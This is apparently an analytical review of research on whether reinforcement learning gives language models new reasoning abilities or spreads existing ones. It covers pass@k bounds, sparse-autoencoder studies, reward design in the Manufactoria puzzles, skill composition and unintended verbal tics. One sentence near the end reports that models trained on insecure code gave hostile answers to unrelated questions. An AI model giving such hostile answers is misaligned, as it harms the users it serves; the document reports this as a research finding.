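The trained model chose 84 of the 2,085 tokens in that response, and nobody tested whether "Wait" alone would have been enough. A well-timed doubt doesn't always help. In a geometry problem about a rhombus, the trained model's "Wait" led to a correct objection that the diagonals need not lie along the axes, but the rest of the response still assumed that they did and gave the wrong answer.

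Other borrowed tokens fit the account less well. In a game where players may remove one or four counters, the base model's top choice for the number removed was two, and the trained model's was four. In another problem, the trained model replaced a length of zero with the correct value, six. Choosing a correct number looks like part of *how* to reason. But numbers made up only 2.2% of the borrowed tokens, and no experiment measured their effect separately.

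Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model's uncertainty predicts where training changed its probabilities most. They took the 10% of positions with the largest changes and trained a classifier to find them from the base model's probabilities and the position in the response. Given one of these positions and one other, the classifier ranked them correctly 97% to 98% of the time. The base model lacked the right token to put there. Choosing "Wait" over a new heading is itself a decision about when to check, so this finding can still fit the claim that training teaches *when*, though it seems to contradict it. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing this directly by borrowing only words like "Wait", at positions where the trained model chooses them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts them equally often.

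### Whether a new policy is a new behaviour

Someone who thinks reinforcement learning only spreads behaviours can point out that the base model writes nearly all the text, carries out the overlap check, and solves as many problems as the trained model when given 256 attempts. Someone who thinks it creates behaviours can reply that much of the gain depends on choices that the base model usually doesn't make and that neither power sampling nor simple rules supply.

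The base model's chance of finding a solution depends on how many such choices the solution needs. Suppose the base model makes each one 30% of the time. If a solution needs four, the base model gets them all right about once in 123 attempts, and has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 256. If it needs eight, the base model succeeds about once in 15,000 attempts, and has less than a 2% chance of doing so in 256. Nobody has measured how many of the roughly 250 borrowed tokens in a response are decisive. But the base model catches up with the trained one within 256 attempts, so most of the AIME problems that the trained model solves probably require only a few unusual choices. Training mainly spread solutions that the base model could already find in that many attempts.

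The trained model now makes good choices regularly across many problems, and one could still call this a new *policy*, much as Dretske's rat gained a new connection between two old abilities. But if making a choice regularly counts as a new behaviour, every case of spread becomes a case of origin. Codex solved the unscrambling exercise once in 200 attempts, so its chance of solving it ten times in a row was about 1 in 10^23. Training that made it reliable would then count as the origin of ten successes in a row.

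It seems better to call a policy new only when a single response needs so many well-placed choices that the base model practically never makes them all. Hide-and-seek shelters that required carrying objects a long way met this condition. The AIME results don't show that the trained model's policy meets it.

### What changed inside the models

Evidence from inside a model might show whether training built something that sampling can't reveal. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They fitted a single autoencoder to the base model and all its later snapshots, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout training.

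In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the largest changes were in the late layers. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. Much of the measured gain came from better formatting. The share of answers that were both right and correctly marked as final rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were right in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features to the base model's activity produced about the same improvement without training.

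Du and colleagues then found 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They sampled the base model 64 times on each, and it solved all 29. However, its average success rate on these problems was already 23.5%, and it solved 78% of them within eight attempts. One wrong greedy answer to a school word problem is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so we can't infer much from this result about problems that a base model fails hundreds of times. Even for problems chosen in this way, 29 successes out of 29 are consistent with the base model being unable to solve up to about 10% in 64 attempts.

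Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 40.8% of answers right in any format, compared with 30.0% for the base model. The confidence intervals for the shorter run imply a test of about 120 problems. If this test was the same size, the gain is about 13 problems, and some of it could be chance. Du and colleagues call it a genuine gain in reasoning, but they don't report repeatedly sampling the base model on the newly solved problems, so training may only have spread reasoning that the base model already produced occasionally.

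The study also identified a small group of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparison group of formatting features changed the score by less than one point. Holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model added about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The base model also uses these features, but they fade as it writes, while in the trained model they stay active. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to change how the model uses an existing mechanism, though the evidence from removing features is clear only for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

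*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning built new kinds of reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It points to 13 features that start near zero and become clearly positive over 58 training steps. One responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, another to "we can write" before a new equation, and a third to the beginning of a structured solution.

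But the number that starts near zero is a score for how specific the feature is to words associated with reasoning, not a measure of how active it is. The score is the feature's share of all activity on those words, adjusted for how evenly it responds to different kinds of them, minus its share on other words. A feature that accounts for 2% of the activity on both reasoning words and other words can score zero even though it is active on both. The score would rise if the feature became more specific to reasoning words without becoming more active.

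The way the study chose features also makes them more likely to look new. It fitted its autoencoder only to the final trained model, so the resulting list of 24,576 features describes that model's activity best and may describe earlier activity poorly. The 13 features come from this list, and the first snapshot is from step 2, not from the base model. No one removed these 13 to test whether the model's reasoning depends on them. The base model already solved 65% of MATH-500, so it could presumably introduce equations and state final answers before training.

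With their shared autoencoder, Du and colleagues instead found that the overlap between the features active in the base model and in later snapshots fell smoothly from 100% to 72%. Some of the newly active features could be new mechanisms. But this type of autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features at a time, so they could also be old mechanisms that became strong enough to be included.

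## A puzzle language the model could not solve before training

On the AIME problems, the base model matched its trained version within 256 attempts, so training had mostly made existing solutions more common. A stronger test of origin needs problems that the base model always fails and that can't be solved by guessing a number. Sun, Cao and colleagues created such problems for DELTA, the collection of programming tasks used in *RL Grokking Recipe*.

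### Factories that sort coloured tapes

Part of DELTA uses Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape with a sequence of colours. *Pullers* remove the colour at the front of the tape and send the robot along a route that depends on that colour. *Painters* add a colour to the back. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the exit and rejects one that hits a dead end or loops forever.

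Sun and colleagues turned the factories into short programs in a syntax they invented. They argue that no language model can have seen this syntax in pretraining, and that the game's own solutions survive only as images on old websites. They also wrote new puzzles instead of reusing the game's levels. The prompt explains the whole language and gives an example, so the model doesn't have to guess the rules.

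The main experiment uses a family of puzzles called HAS, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The goal of each is to build a factory that accepts a tape only if it contains a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red (BRRR). The usual solution is a *finite-state machine* that only has to track how much of the sequence it has just matched. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, already used this approach before training. The table compares the programs it wrote for BRRR before and after training, showing how much of the sequence each machine counts as matched after reading the next colour.

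| Matched so far | Before training: reads B | Before training: reads R | After training: reads B | After training: reads R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | Reject | B | Nothing |
| B | Reject | BR | B | BR |
| BR | Reject | BRR | B | BRR |
| BRR | Reject | Accept | B | Accept |

The earlier program rejects a tape at the first colour that doesn't fit, so it accepts only tapes that *begin* with BRRR. The later program keeps reading and treats an unexpected B as a possible new start of the sequence. On the tape RBRRR, it skips the first R, where the earlier program stops, and finds the sequence.

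The language was therefore new to the model, but the algorithm probably wasn't, since computing textbooks explain how to search for a sequence this way. HAS is also in the second-easiest of DELTA's four levels, which reflect the average scores of four well-known language models, so other models could presumably solve some of it. The experiment is better evidence about how a working program can originate than about how a new algorithm can originate.

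### Three ways to reward a program

A checker runs each program on a set of test tapes. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct never wrote a program that passed every test, even with 128 attempts per puzzle. Sun and colleagues then compared three ways of rewarding the model.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| The share of tests passed | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
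| The share of tests passed for about 100 steps, then all or nothing | Under 1% fully correct for another 450 steps or so, then a jump to nearly 100% |

All-or-nothing reward failed because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group scores zero. After training with the combined scheme, the model could solve all 100 test puzzles. Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, showed a similar jump on HAS.

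Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but it differs from grokking in the addition network. That network memorised its training examples before it could handle new ones, whereas this model solved almost none of its training puzzles until the jump. Reward can produce this pattern without any sudden discovery, as in the earlier calculation with two responses. If a response starts with a probability of 0.1%, about 89% of the time it takes to reach 50% passes before it reaches 1%.

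If the delay occurs because successes are rare, reusing them should shorten it. Sun and colleagues stored the model's successful programs and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the rise after it was slower than without reuse. They also showed the model which tests it had failed and let it continue its answer. This also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong program.

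### What 12,800 failures prove

If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, all 12,800 attempts failed. Its average success rate was therefore below 0.023%, or about 1 in 4,300, with 95% confidence.

The bound is much weaker for a single puzzle. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the general formula. After *K* independent failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *s* is

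$$s \le 1-0.05^{1/K}$$

This comes to 2.3% for 128 attempts and 1.16% for 256. The model could fail a puzzle 128 times even if it solves that puzzle once in 50 attempts on average.

The model makes far more attempts in training than it did in the test. Each step uses 48 puzzles with 16 attempts per puzzle, or 768 programs, so 17 steps exceed the test's 12,800 attempts. The next table shows how often successes would occur at various rates. Its last column gives the number of steps until 35 groups of 16 attempts can be expected to contain a success.

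| Success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 steps | Steps until 35 groups contain one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,680 | 5 |
| 0.023% (the 95% bound) | 180 | 195 |
| 0.01% | 77 | 456 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.8 | 46,000 |

The figure of 35 comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, then used GRPO to teach the models to try another tool when the key had failed repeatedly. They controlled how rare this switch was by varying how often the games showed it. Half of the runs learned to switch when about 35 groups could be expected to contain a successful switch. With about 10 such groups expected, one run in ten learned it, and with about 80, nine in ten did.

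When the switch appeared in the games in only 1 of 232 decisions made after two failures, no run learned it with the usual amount of training. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning could therefore discover the switch, but not with the usual amount of training.

The threshold may not apply to HAS, because these models had at most 85 million parameters, and a lower learning rate could double or triple the number of groups they needed. If it roughly applies, a rate near the 95% bound should have given all-or-nothing training a fair chance of succeeding within a few hundred steps. That training failed, which suggests that the true rate was lower. This is weak evidence if it comes from one run, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that identical settings near the threshold can succeed or fail by chance.

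In one sense, training found the successful programs rather than created them, because the model sampled each one itself without a demonstration to copy. But partial credit had already changed the model before all-or-nothing training began. Suppose this raised the rate of complete programs from one in a million to one in 10,000. The average wait for a complete program would fall from about 1,300 steps to 13. The model would still have to find the first one by chance, but the earlier reward for incomplete programs would explain why it could do so in a practical amount of time.

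If the model gets 12,800 attempts before training, the behaviour counts as originating in training, and reward helps explain its origin. With many millions of attempts, it might turn out that training only spread the behaviour, because 12,800 failures are compatible with a success rate of either 1 in 10,000 or one in a trillion. At one in a million, all-or-nothing training might also have worked eventually, but 46,000 steps would have taken more than four months, since Sun and colleagues needed about three days and 16 high-end processors for 1,000.

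### Why partial credit helped and then stalled

Suppose the checker uses ten tapes for BRRR, five of which contain the sequence. A program that rejects everything gets five right. One that accepts tapes beginning with BRRR might get six. A third might start over after each mismatch without checking whether an unexpected B begins a new match. It would fail only on tapes such as BBRRR, and might get nine. All-or-nothing reward gives all three programs zero, while partial credit gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which lets the model improve before it has solved any puzzle.

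The same partial credit can hold the model back later. Suppose that, in a group of 16 programs, eight score 0.5, seven score 0.9 and one is fully correct. GRPO's formula gives the correct program a weight of about 1.4 and each of the seven nearly correct programs a weight of about 0.9, or 6.5 in total, so most of the positive weight goes to programs that are nearly correct. With all-or-nothing reward, the correct program would get a weight of about 3.9, and the nearly correct ones would count as failures. This may be why training with partial credit stalled and why switching to the stricter reward helped. It resembles the coverage collapse described earlier, in which a common response with a slightly lower reward crowds out a rare response with the highest reward.

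Partial credit plays the same role as the useful intermediates in Neander's argument. But each form of her gene already helps its carrier, while a factory that sorts nine tapes out of ten earned something only because people decided to score the tests separately. The experiment is therefore more like Skinner's shaping, where a trainer feeds the pigeon for turning towards the spot. In a summary of their work, Sun and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely". The people who designed the reward are thus part of the explanation for the new programs, even though the reward contained no program to copy.

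Partial credit doesn't always lead to a full solution. In a harder family called PREPEND, the factory must add a sequence such as BR to the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed them all.

The rules of the language may explain why. Painters can only add colours at the back, so the factory has to paint a marker followed by BR, then move the original colours from front to back one at a time until it reaches the marker. A program that only paints BR at the back gives the right result on an empty tape, or on one that already consists of repeated BRs, and fails on all others. Few half-finished programs pass more tests than this one, so there is little for partial credit to reward, as with two words in Arthur's word game that have no chain between them.

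### Which easier problems lead to harder ones

Easier puzzles can also serve as intermediate steps. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles, such as accepting tapes that start with a given sequence. They then trained one version on REGEX, a family of puzzles about matching repeated patterns, and another on COMPR, in which the factory reads the tape as a binary number and accepts it if the number is large enough. Finally, they trained both versions on HAS.

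REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult, but only the version trained on REGEX went on to master HAS. The version trained on COMPR stayed at a low success rate. Sun and colleagues think this is because REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns, whereas COMPR involves comparing numbers. This is plausible, but it would take repeated runs to rule out the kind of luck that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed.

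Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a similar pattern in a different task. The model is given a list of connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of length ten, and must output the path from the centre to a particular endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded before training, and it still never succeeded after training with any of four reinforcement learning methods.

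Two of these methods were designed to credit single steps of reasoning, based on whether a step makes a right final answer more likely when a model continues from there. No continuation ever reached the right answer, so every step earned zero. In Manufactoria, by contrast, the tests could give a program partial credit even if the model had never written a correct one. When Prakash and Buvanesh also used stronger models to judge the steps, about half or slightly more earned some credit, but the model still failed and often began to repeat itself. Frequent rewards are therefore not enough if they don't lead the model towards something it can do.

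Adding smaller networks to the training set worked, but only if they were of the right kind:

- **Five branches of length five:** the model learned to solve the large networks too.
- **Two branches of length five:** it often explored only two branches, which is enough for these networks but not for ten.
- **Five branches of length two:** it learned to look up the answer directly in the list and didn't learn to backtrack from a wrong branch.

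A mixture of all three with the large networks also worked, so a trainer doesn't have to know in advance which size will help.

The most informative result about origin is that a model trained only on networks with five branches of length five solved about 65% of large networks, although no large network had ever earned it a reward. Rewarding the model for one task had enabled it to solve another, as the calculation about shared parameters predicts. An even clearer example is one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, in which the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during training. Its probability of switching to that tool on that type still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned to switch on the other types.

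In all these cases, people chose the easier tasks. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) studies in theory how a learner could design its own easier tasks by breaking a long problem into shorter ones, learning those and combining the results. If this works in practice, a human trainer would no longer have to supply the intermediate steps, though the learner would still need problems that can be divided in this way.

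### Tests on bouncing balls

To test how far newly learned skills extend, Sun and colleagues used another part of DELTA, in which the model writes a program that predicts where a bouncing object will be at a given time. The objects and their containers are polygons, and either can rotate. The base model could already solve some of the basic problems, so the reward was all or nothing from the start. Training used 1,000 problems of each of six basic types, and success on them jumped to about 70% around step 200.

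| Test problems | Fully correct after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, same types as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Two skills together that training had kept separate | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | Near zero |

The combined problems include a container that moves while gravity acts on the ball. The model solved almost none of these before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easy to combine because a model can put the code for each effect side by side without inventing a new method.

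They interpret the failure on repeating motion as an inability to find solutions of a new kind. But the model's programs may instead have been inexact, since an exact simulator would handle repeating motion like any other, without having to detect the repetition. The test also requires positions over several cycles, which gives small errors time to grow. The near-zero scores show that the skill had limits, but not that the missing part was a new idea.

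### Adding a teacher

Some newer work claims that curricula can also extend what a model can do in mathematics and science. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested models on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops applying. Reinforcement learning rarely fixed a type of problem that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, and neither a different reward nor more training changed this. The researchers had more success when they gave the base model the right formula, collected its solutions, and trained it to produce those solutions without the formula. This added 33 percentage points (95% interval 21 to 46). The improvement depended on a hint from outside the model, although the model wrote the solutions itself.

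Cai and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with a little help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sample the current model 256 times per training problem to find the problems it rarely or never solves. The teacher writes solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model is trained on the solutions and then with GRPO. They tested five models on MATH500 and the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. On average, their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

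The results for individual problems also favour the curriculum. For each model, the table shows how many of 560 problems it did not solve in 256 attempts. The number lost can be calculated from the other three numbers.

| Model | Unsolved before | Gained | Lost | Unsolved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 | 44 |
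| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 | 128 |
| Total | 538 | 226 | 38 | 350 |

Gains outnumber losses by about six to one, which is too large a difference for chance in sampling to explain. ProRL, by contrast, lost more questions than it gained.

However, the base models' scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B got only 20% of MATH500 right at the first attempt, although the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71% in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which learned to reason from a much stronger model, got 15%. The test settings may have lowered these scores, for example by cutting off long answers or rejecting their format. If so, some of the gain from training could come from adapting to those settings. The paper also gives two different first-attempt MATH500 scores for the curriculum version of Qwen2.5-7B, 63.9%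 in one table and 46.1% in another.

Even if the gains are real, reward alone may not have produced them. A few dozen solutions can have a large effect, since imitation can make a rare response common enough for reward to reinforce it. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the base model and with ordinary RLVR, so they can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the curriculum. Training one model on the solutions without GRPO, and another on the same sequence of problems without the solutions, would show how much each contributed.

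## New skills combined from old ones

The model that learned to predict bouncing balls could often combine two effects it had practised only separately. If reinforcement learning generally makes this possible, getting better at the parts of a task could enable a model to do the whole task, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. Several groups have tested this with invented skills, so they know which parts a model has learned and which combinations it has never seen.

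### Functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters. One removes the vowels, one sorts the letters, and one deletes any letter that repeats the one before it, which turns "tihess" into "tihes". The functions have names such as func_16, which don't describe what they do.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, first learned the functions one at a time. It was given a function's definition and worked out the result for various strings. The researchers then removed the definition from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce its correct solutions. Training a model on its own correct answers is called *rejection fine-tuning*. After about 116,000 examples, the model could apply a function from its name alone.

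The next stage used nested functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), where the model has to apply func_16 to x and then func_2 to the result. One copy of the model trained on such pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right final string and 0 for anything else. A second copy trained on the same pairs by repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning, and a third trained by reinforcement learning on single functions only. The copies were tested on nested problems made from functions that this stage of training had never combined.

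| Training after the single functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%.

Both methods learned from the model's own correct answers, so the comparison is not quite between reward and demonstration. But reinforcement learning draws new samples after every small update, while rejection fine-tuning generates a large batch and trains on all of it before generating another. The reinforcement learning method used here, a variant of GRPO, also makes failed answers less likely. The extra rounds of selection or the penalty for failure could explain the difference in results, and the experiment doesn't separate the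 two.

Yuan and colleagues then had another language model sort the answers to three-function problems. Before the model trained on pairs, more than half of its answers ignored the nesting, for example by applying only one function, and over a third misread it. Afterwards, none ignored it. The model got 28% right, and in another 55% it handled the nesting correctly but made a mistake within a function.

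This may be less of a new ability than it seems. The 116,000 single-function examples could have taught the model to stop after one function, in which case reinforcement learning would have restored a behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original model on nested functions with visible definitions would help settle this.

Repeated sampling gives better evidence that training gave the model a new ability. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the untrained one shrank with more attempts, as in the pass@k comparisons in mathematics. With five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the growing lead. A model can skip a function and still get the right answer if that function would have left the string unchanged, but this should help the untrained model more, since it ignores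 functions more often.

The training also helped with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model that had learned the game's basic arithmetic but had no further training solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on string problems that included pairs of functions raised this to 35%, while reinforcement learning on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the game's basic arithmetic failed completely.

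Success on deeper nesting could partly reflect an ability to handle longer problems. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How Does RL Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse this ability with combining skills. They sorted Countdown solutions by the structure of the calculation and withheld some patterns from training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a fuller account of the work, reports that the base model had little or no ability to tell when to use the withheld patterns, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. It could tell after reinforcement learning on other patterns.

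### How small gains multiply

There is a simpler way for training on parts to help with the whole. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *q*, and the steps are independent. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

$$q^n$$

Ten steps at 60% give 0.6%, and ten steps at 95% give 60%. The improvement in each step is modest, but it multiplies.

| Steps | Success at 60% per step | Chance of a success in 256 attempts | Success at 95% per step |
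|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 7.8% | Nearly 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 79% | 60% |
| 20 | 1 in 27,000 | 0.9% | 36% |
| 30 | 1 in 4.5 million | 0.006% | 21% |

The model could probably already solve the ten-step task within 256 attempts, so training only spread that solution. It had practically no chance of solving the 30-step task in that many attempts, but after training on single steps it could do so in a handful.

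*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests this account with four invented systems of calculation. In one, the model combines two settings of three lettered rotors by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, starting from A = 0 and wrapping around after Z, so A, C, Z and B, B, C give B, D, B. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families were trained with GRPO on 12,800 one-operation problems, then tested on 800 problems with two to five operations.

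Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and these averaged 60%. For a five-step problem, 60% corresponds to about 90% success on each step. The product of the success rates on the steps correlated with success on the whole problem, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

As with the factory puzzles, though, 128 failed attempts don't show that the model couldn't solve a problem. In the paper's example, five steps that each succeed 30% of the time give an overall success rate of 0.24%, and so a 91% chance of finding a solution in 1,000 attempts. The reward on single operations also began near zero, so some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer, which would help with every problem.

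### When good parts are not enough

The string function results show a limit of this account. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model got about 90% of them right. At that rate, it should have got two in a row right 81% of the time and three in a row 73% of the time, but the actual figures were under 25% and near zero.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found an even larger gap with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 47210 into 72104 and then 02104. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly. The formula predicts nearly perfect results on sequences of two to four operations, but each model failed all 9,600 attempts.

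*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Reinforcement learning on single operations gave small gains when the model repeated one operation many times, and little or no gain when insertions and deletions alternated. Training on whole sequences improved performance on both the sequences and the single operations. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately, often with over 69% accuracy on each, nearly always failed when a problem needed both.

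One can fix the formula by counting the transitions between operations as steps. At each transition, the model must detect that another operation follows, choose the right one and carry the last result forward. If it does this only 1% of the time, it will rarely solve the whole problem, even if it performs each operation perfectly. The rotor problems may have avoided this difficulty because they resemble ordinary sums with several terms, which models can already work through one term at a time.

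Reinforcement learning can improve these transitions, but only if some complete sequences succeed. When Qu applied GRPO to the three models, two stayed at zero and the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48% on average. Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so as few as one attempt in 21,000 may have succeeded. When the models were first shown 100 worked sequences, reinforcement learning also improved the other two, raising Qwen3-1.7B from 6% to 45% and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 5% to 31%.

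*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same need for examples in another kind of algebra. After supervised training that included two-part problems, reinforcement learning improved results on problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part problems, it didn't improve results, even though the model could solve the individual parts. The paper describes this as "in tension" with the string-function results. The two findings are compatible if the string model already solved some pairs by itself, as its high pass@k on them suggests.

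### Is the choice of level arbitrary?

In the 30-step example, selection spread steps that each already worked 60% of the time, though it looks like the origin of the ability to do the whole task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes reinforcement learning as amplifying existing skills at the small scale, which looks like creating new ones at the large scale.

The best argument that the choice is arbitrary is that steps have no natural size. The experiment counts combining two rotor settings as one step, but this takes three additions, each of which the model writes as several tokens. If a step is a single token, nearly every change counts as spread. If it is ten successes in a row, as in the Codex example, nearly any improvement could count as an origin. These descriptions all follow from the same probabilities, so we learn nothing more about the model by choosing between them.

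However, the descriptions can lead to different predictions. If success depends only on the named operations, rewarding those operations should be enough. This was roughly true of the algebra problems, but for the string functions the model had to acquire something beyond the named operations, which also helped with Countdown.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) shows that a model's score on a whole task can also be a poor guide to how much it will improve with training. It compared models that started with similar scores on a task combining two skills. One had learned the skills separately, while the others had trained on examples of the combined task. After identical reinforcement learning, the first model's score nearly doubled, while the others barely improved.

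Testing the parts of a task separately has limits, because the researchers' list of parts may not match how the model works. Qu trained some models on the digit-moving operation alone and then on 300 worked sequences containing both operations. Before reinforcement learning, these models almost always failed the adding operation when tested on it alone, but afterwards they solved 17% to 40% of sequences on average. Qu also acknowledges that these experiments don't yet show that testing the parts predicts the results of training better than testing the whole task.

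Evidence can thus help identify which parts changed and whether they account for the improvement, but it can't determine how large a task must be to count as a skill. A claim about origin doesn't require that threshold. Once someone names a task and a number of attempts, whether training brought the task within reach is a factual question. The spread of the steps can then explain the skill's origin, just as the spread of G2 explains the origin of G3 in Neander's example.

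### How much a model must have seen before

In most of these experiments, the researchers did not control the models' pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, instead pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations and could present the same calculation as a story about zoo animals or about schools. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely.

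To measure the effect of prior exposure, they pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and a varying share of school problems with only two operations. They then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems with 2 to 20 operations, half about zoos and half about schools. When school problems had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to extend their skill to harder school problems. With 1%, or roughly 100 million tokens, the models succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations. Sufficient exposure improved pass@128 by up to 60 percentage points.

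The 1% figure is not a general threshold. When the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of difficulty, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When pretraining included 1% of school problems but only easy ones, reinforcement learning had to include some school problems too. A 10% share at that stage improved pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points, while a share of 1% or less had little effect. A model that had never seen a school problem would also have had almost no training on the words found only in those problems, so its failure may be partly due to unfamiliar words rather than an inability to combine operations.

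Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested whether reinforcement learning could extend a skill to longer calculations. They pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, so it only spread existing solutions. The base model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on the 11 to 14 range also raised pass@128 on the 15 to 20 range. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations brought little improvement, presumably because too few attempts earned a reward.

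The gain from reinforcement learning also depended on the share of pretraining data made up of the hardest problems in the original range. When that share was 20%, reinforcement learning added the most, over 22 points of pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It added less when the share was half, although models pretrained on more of the hardest problems still performed better after reinforcement learning.

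## Habits that spread beyond what was rewarded

The experiments with invented skills tested abilities that researchers wanted their models to gain. Training can also give a model habits that nobody intended, and these can appear in situations where training never rewarded them. For example, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, and models trained on insecure code gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

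### How the goblins multiplied

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how goblins, gremlins and other creatures got into the metaphors its models use. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

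A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, so models were already using "goblin" before GPT-5.1. Those earlier uses may not have been metaphors, because the count also includes goblins in stories and games. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the text needs, and recommends comparing its frequency with that in writing for a similar purpose and audience. OpenAI later classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

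Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a link to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose. Choosing it gave the model a *system prompt*, an instruction that comes before the conversation, asking for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response was

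$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

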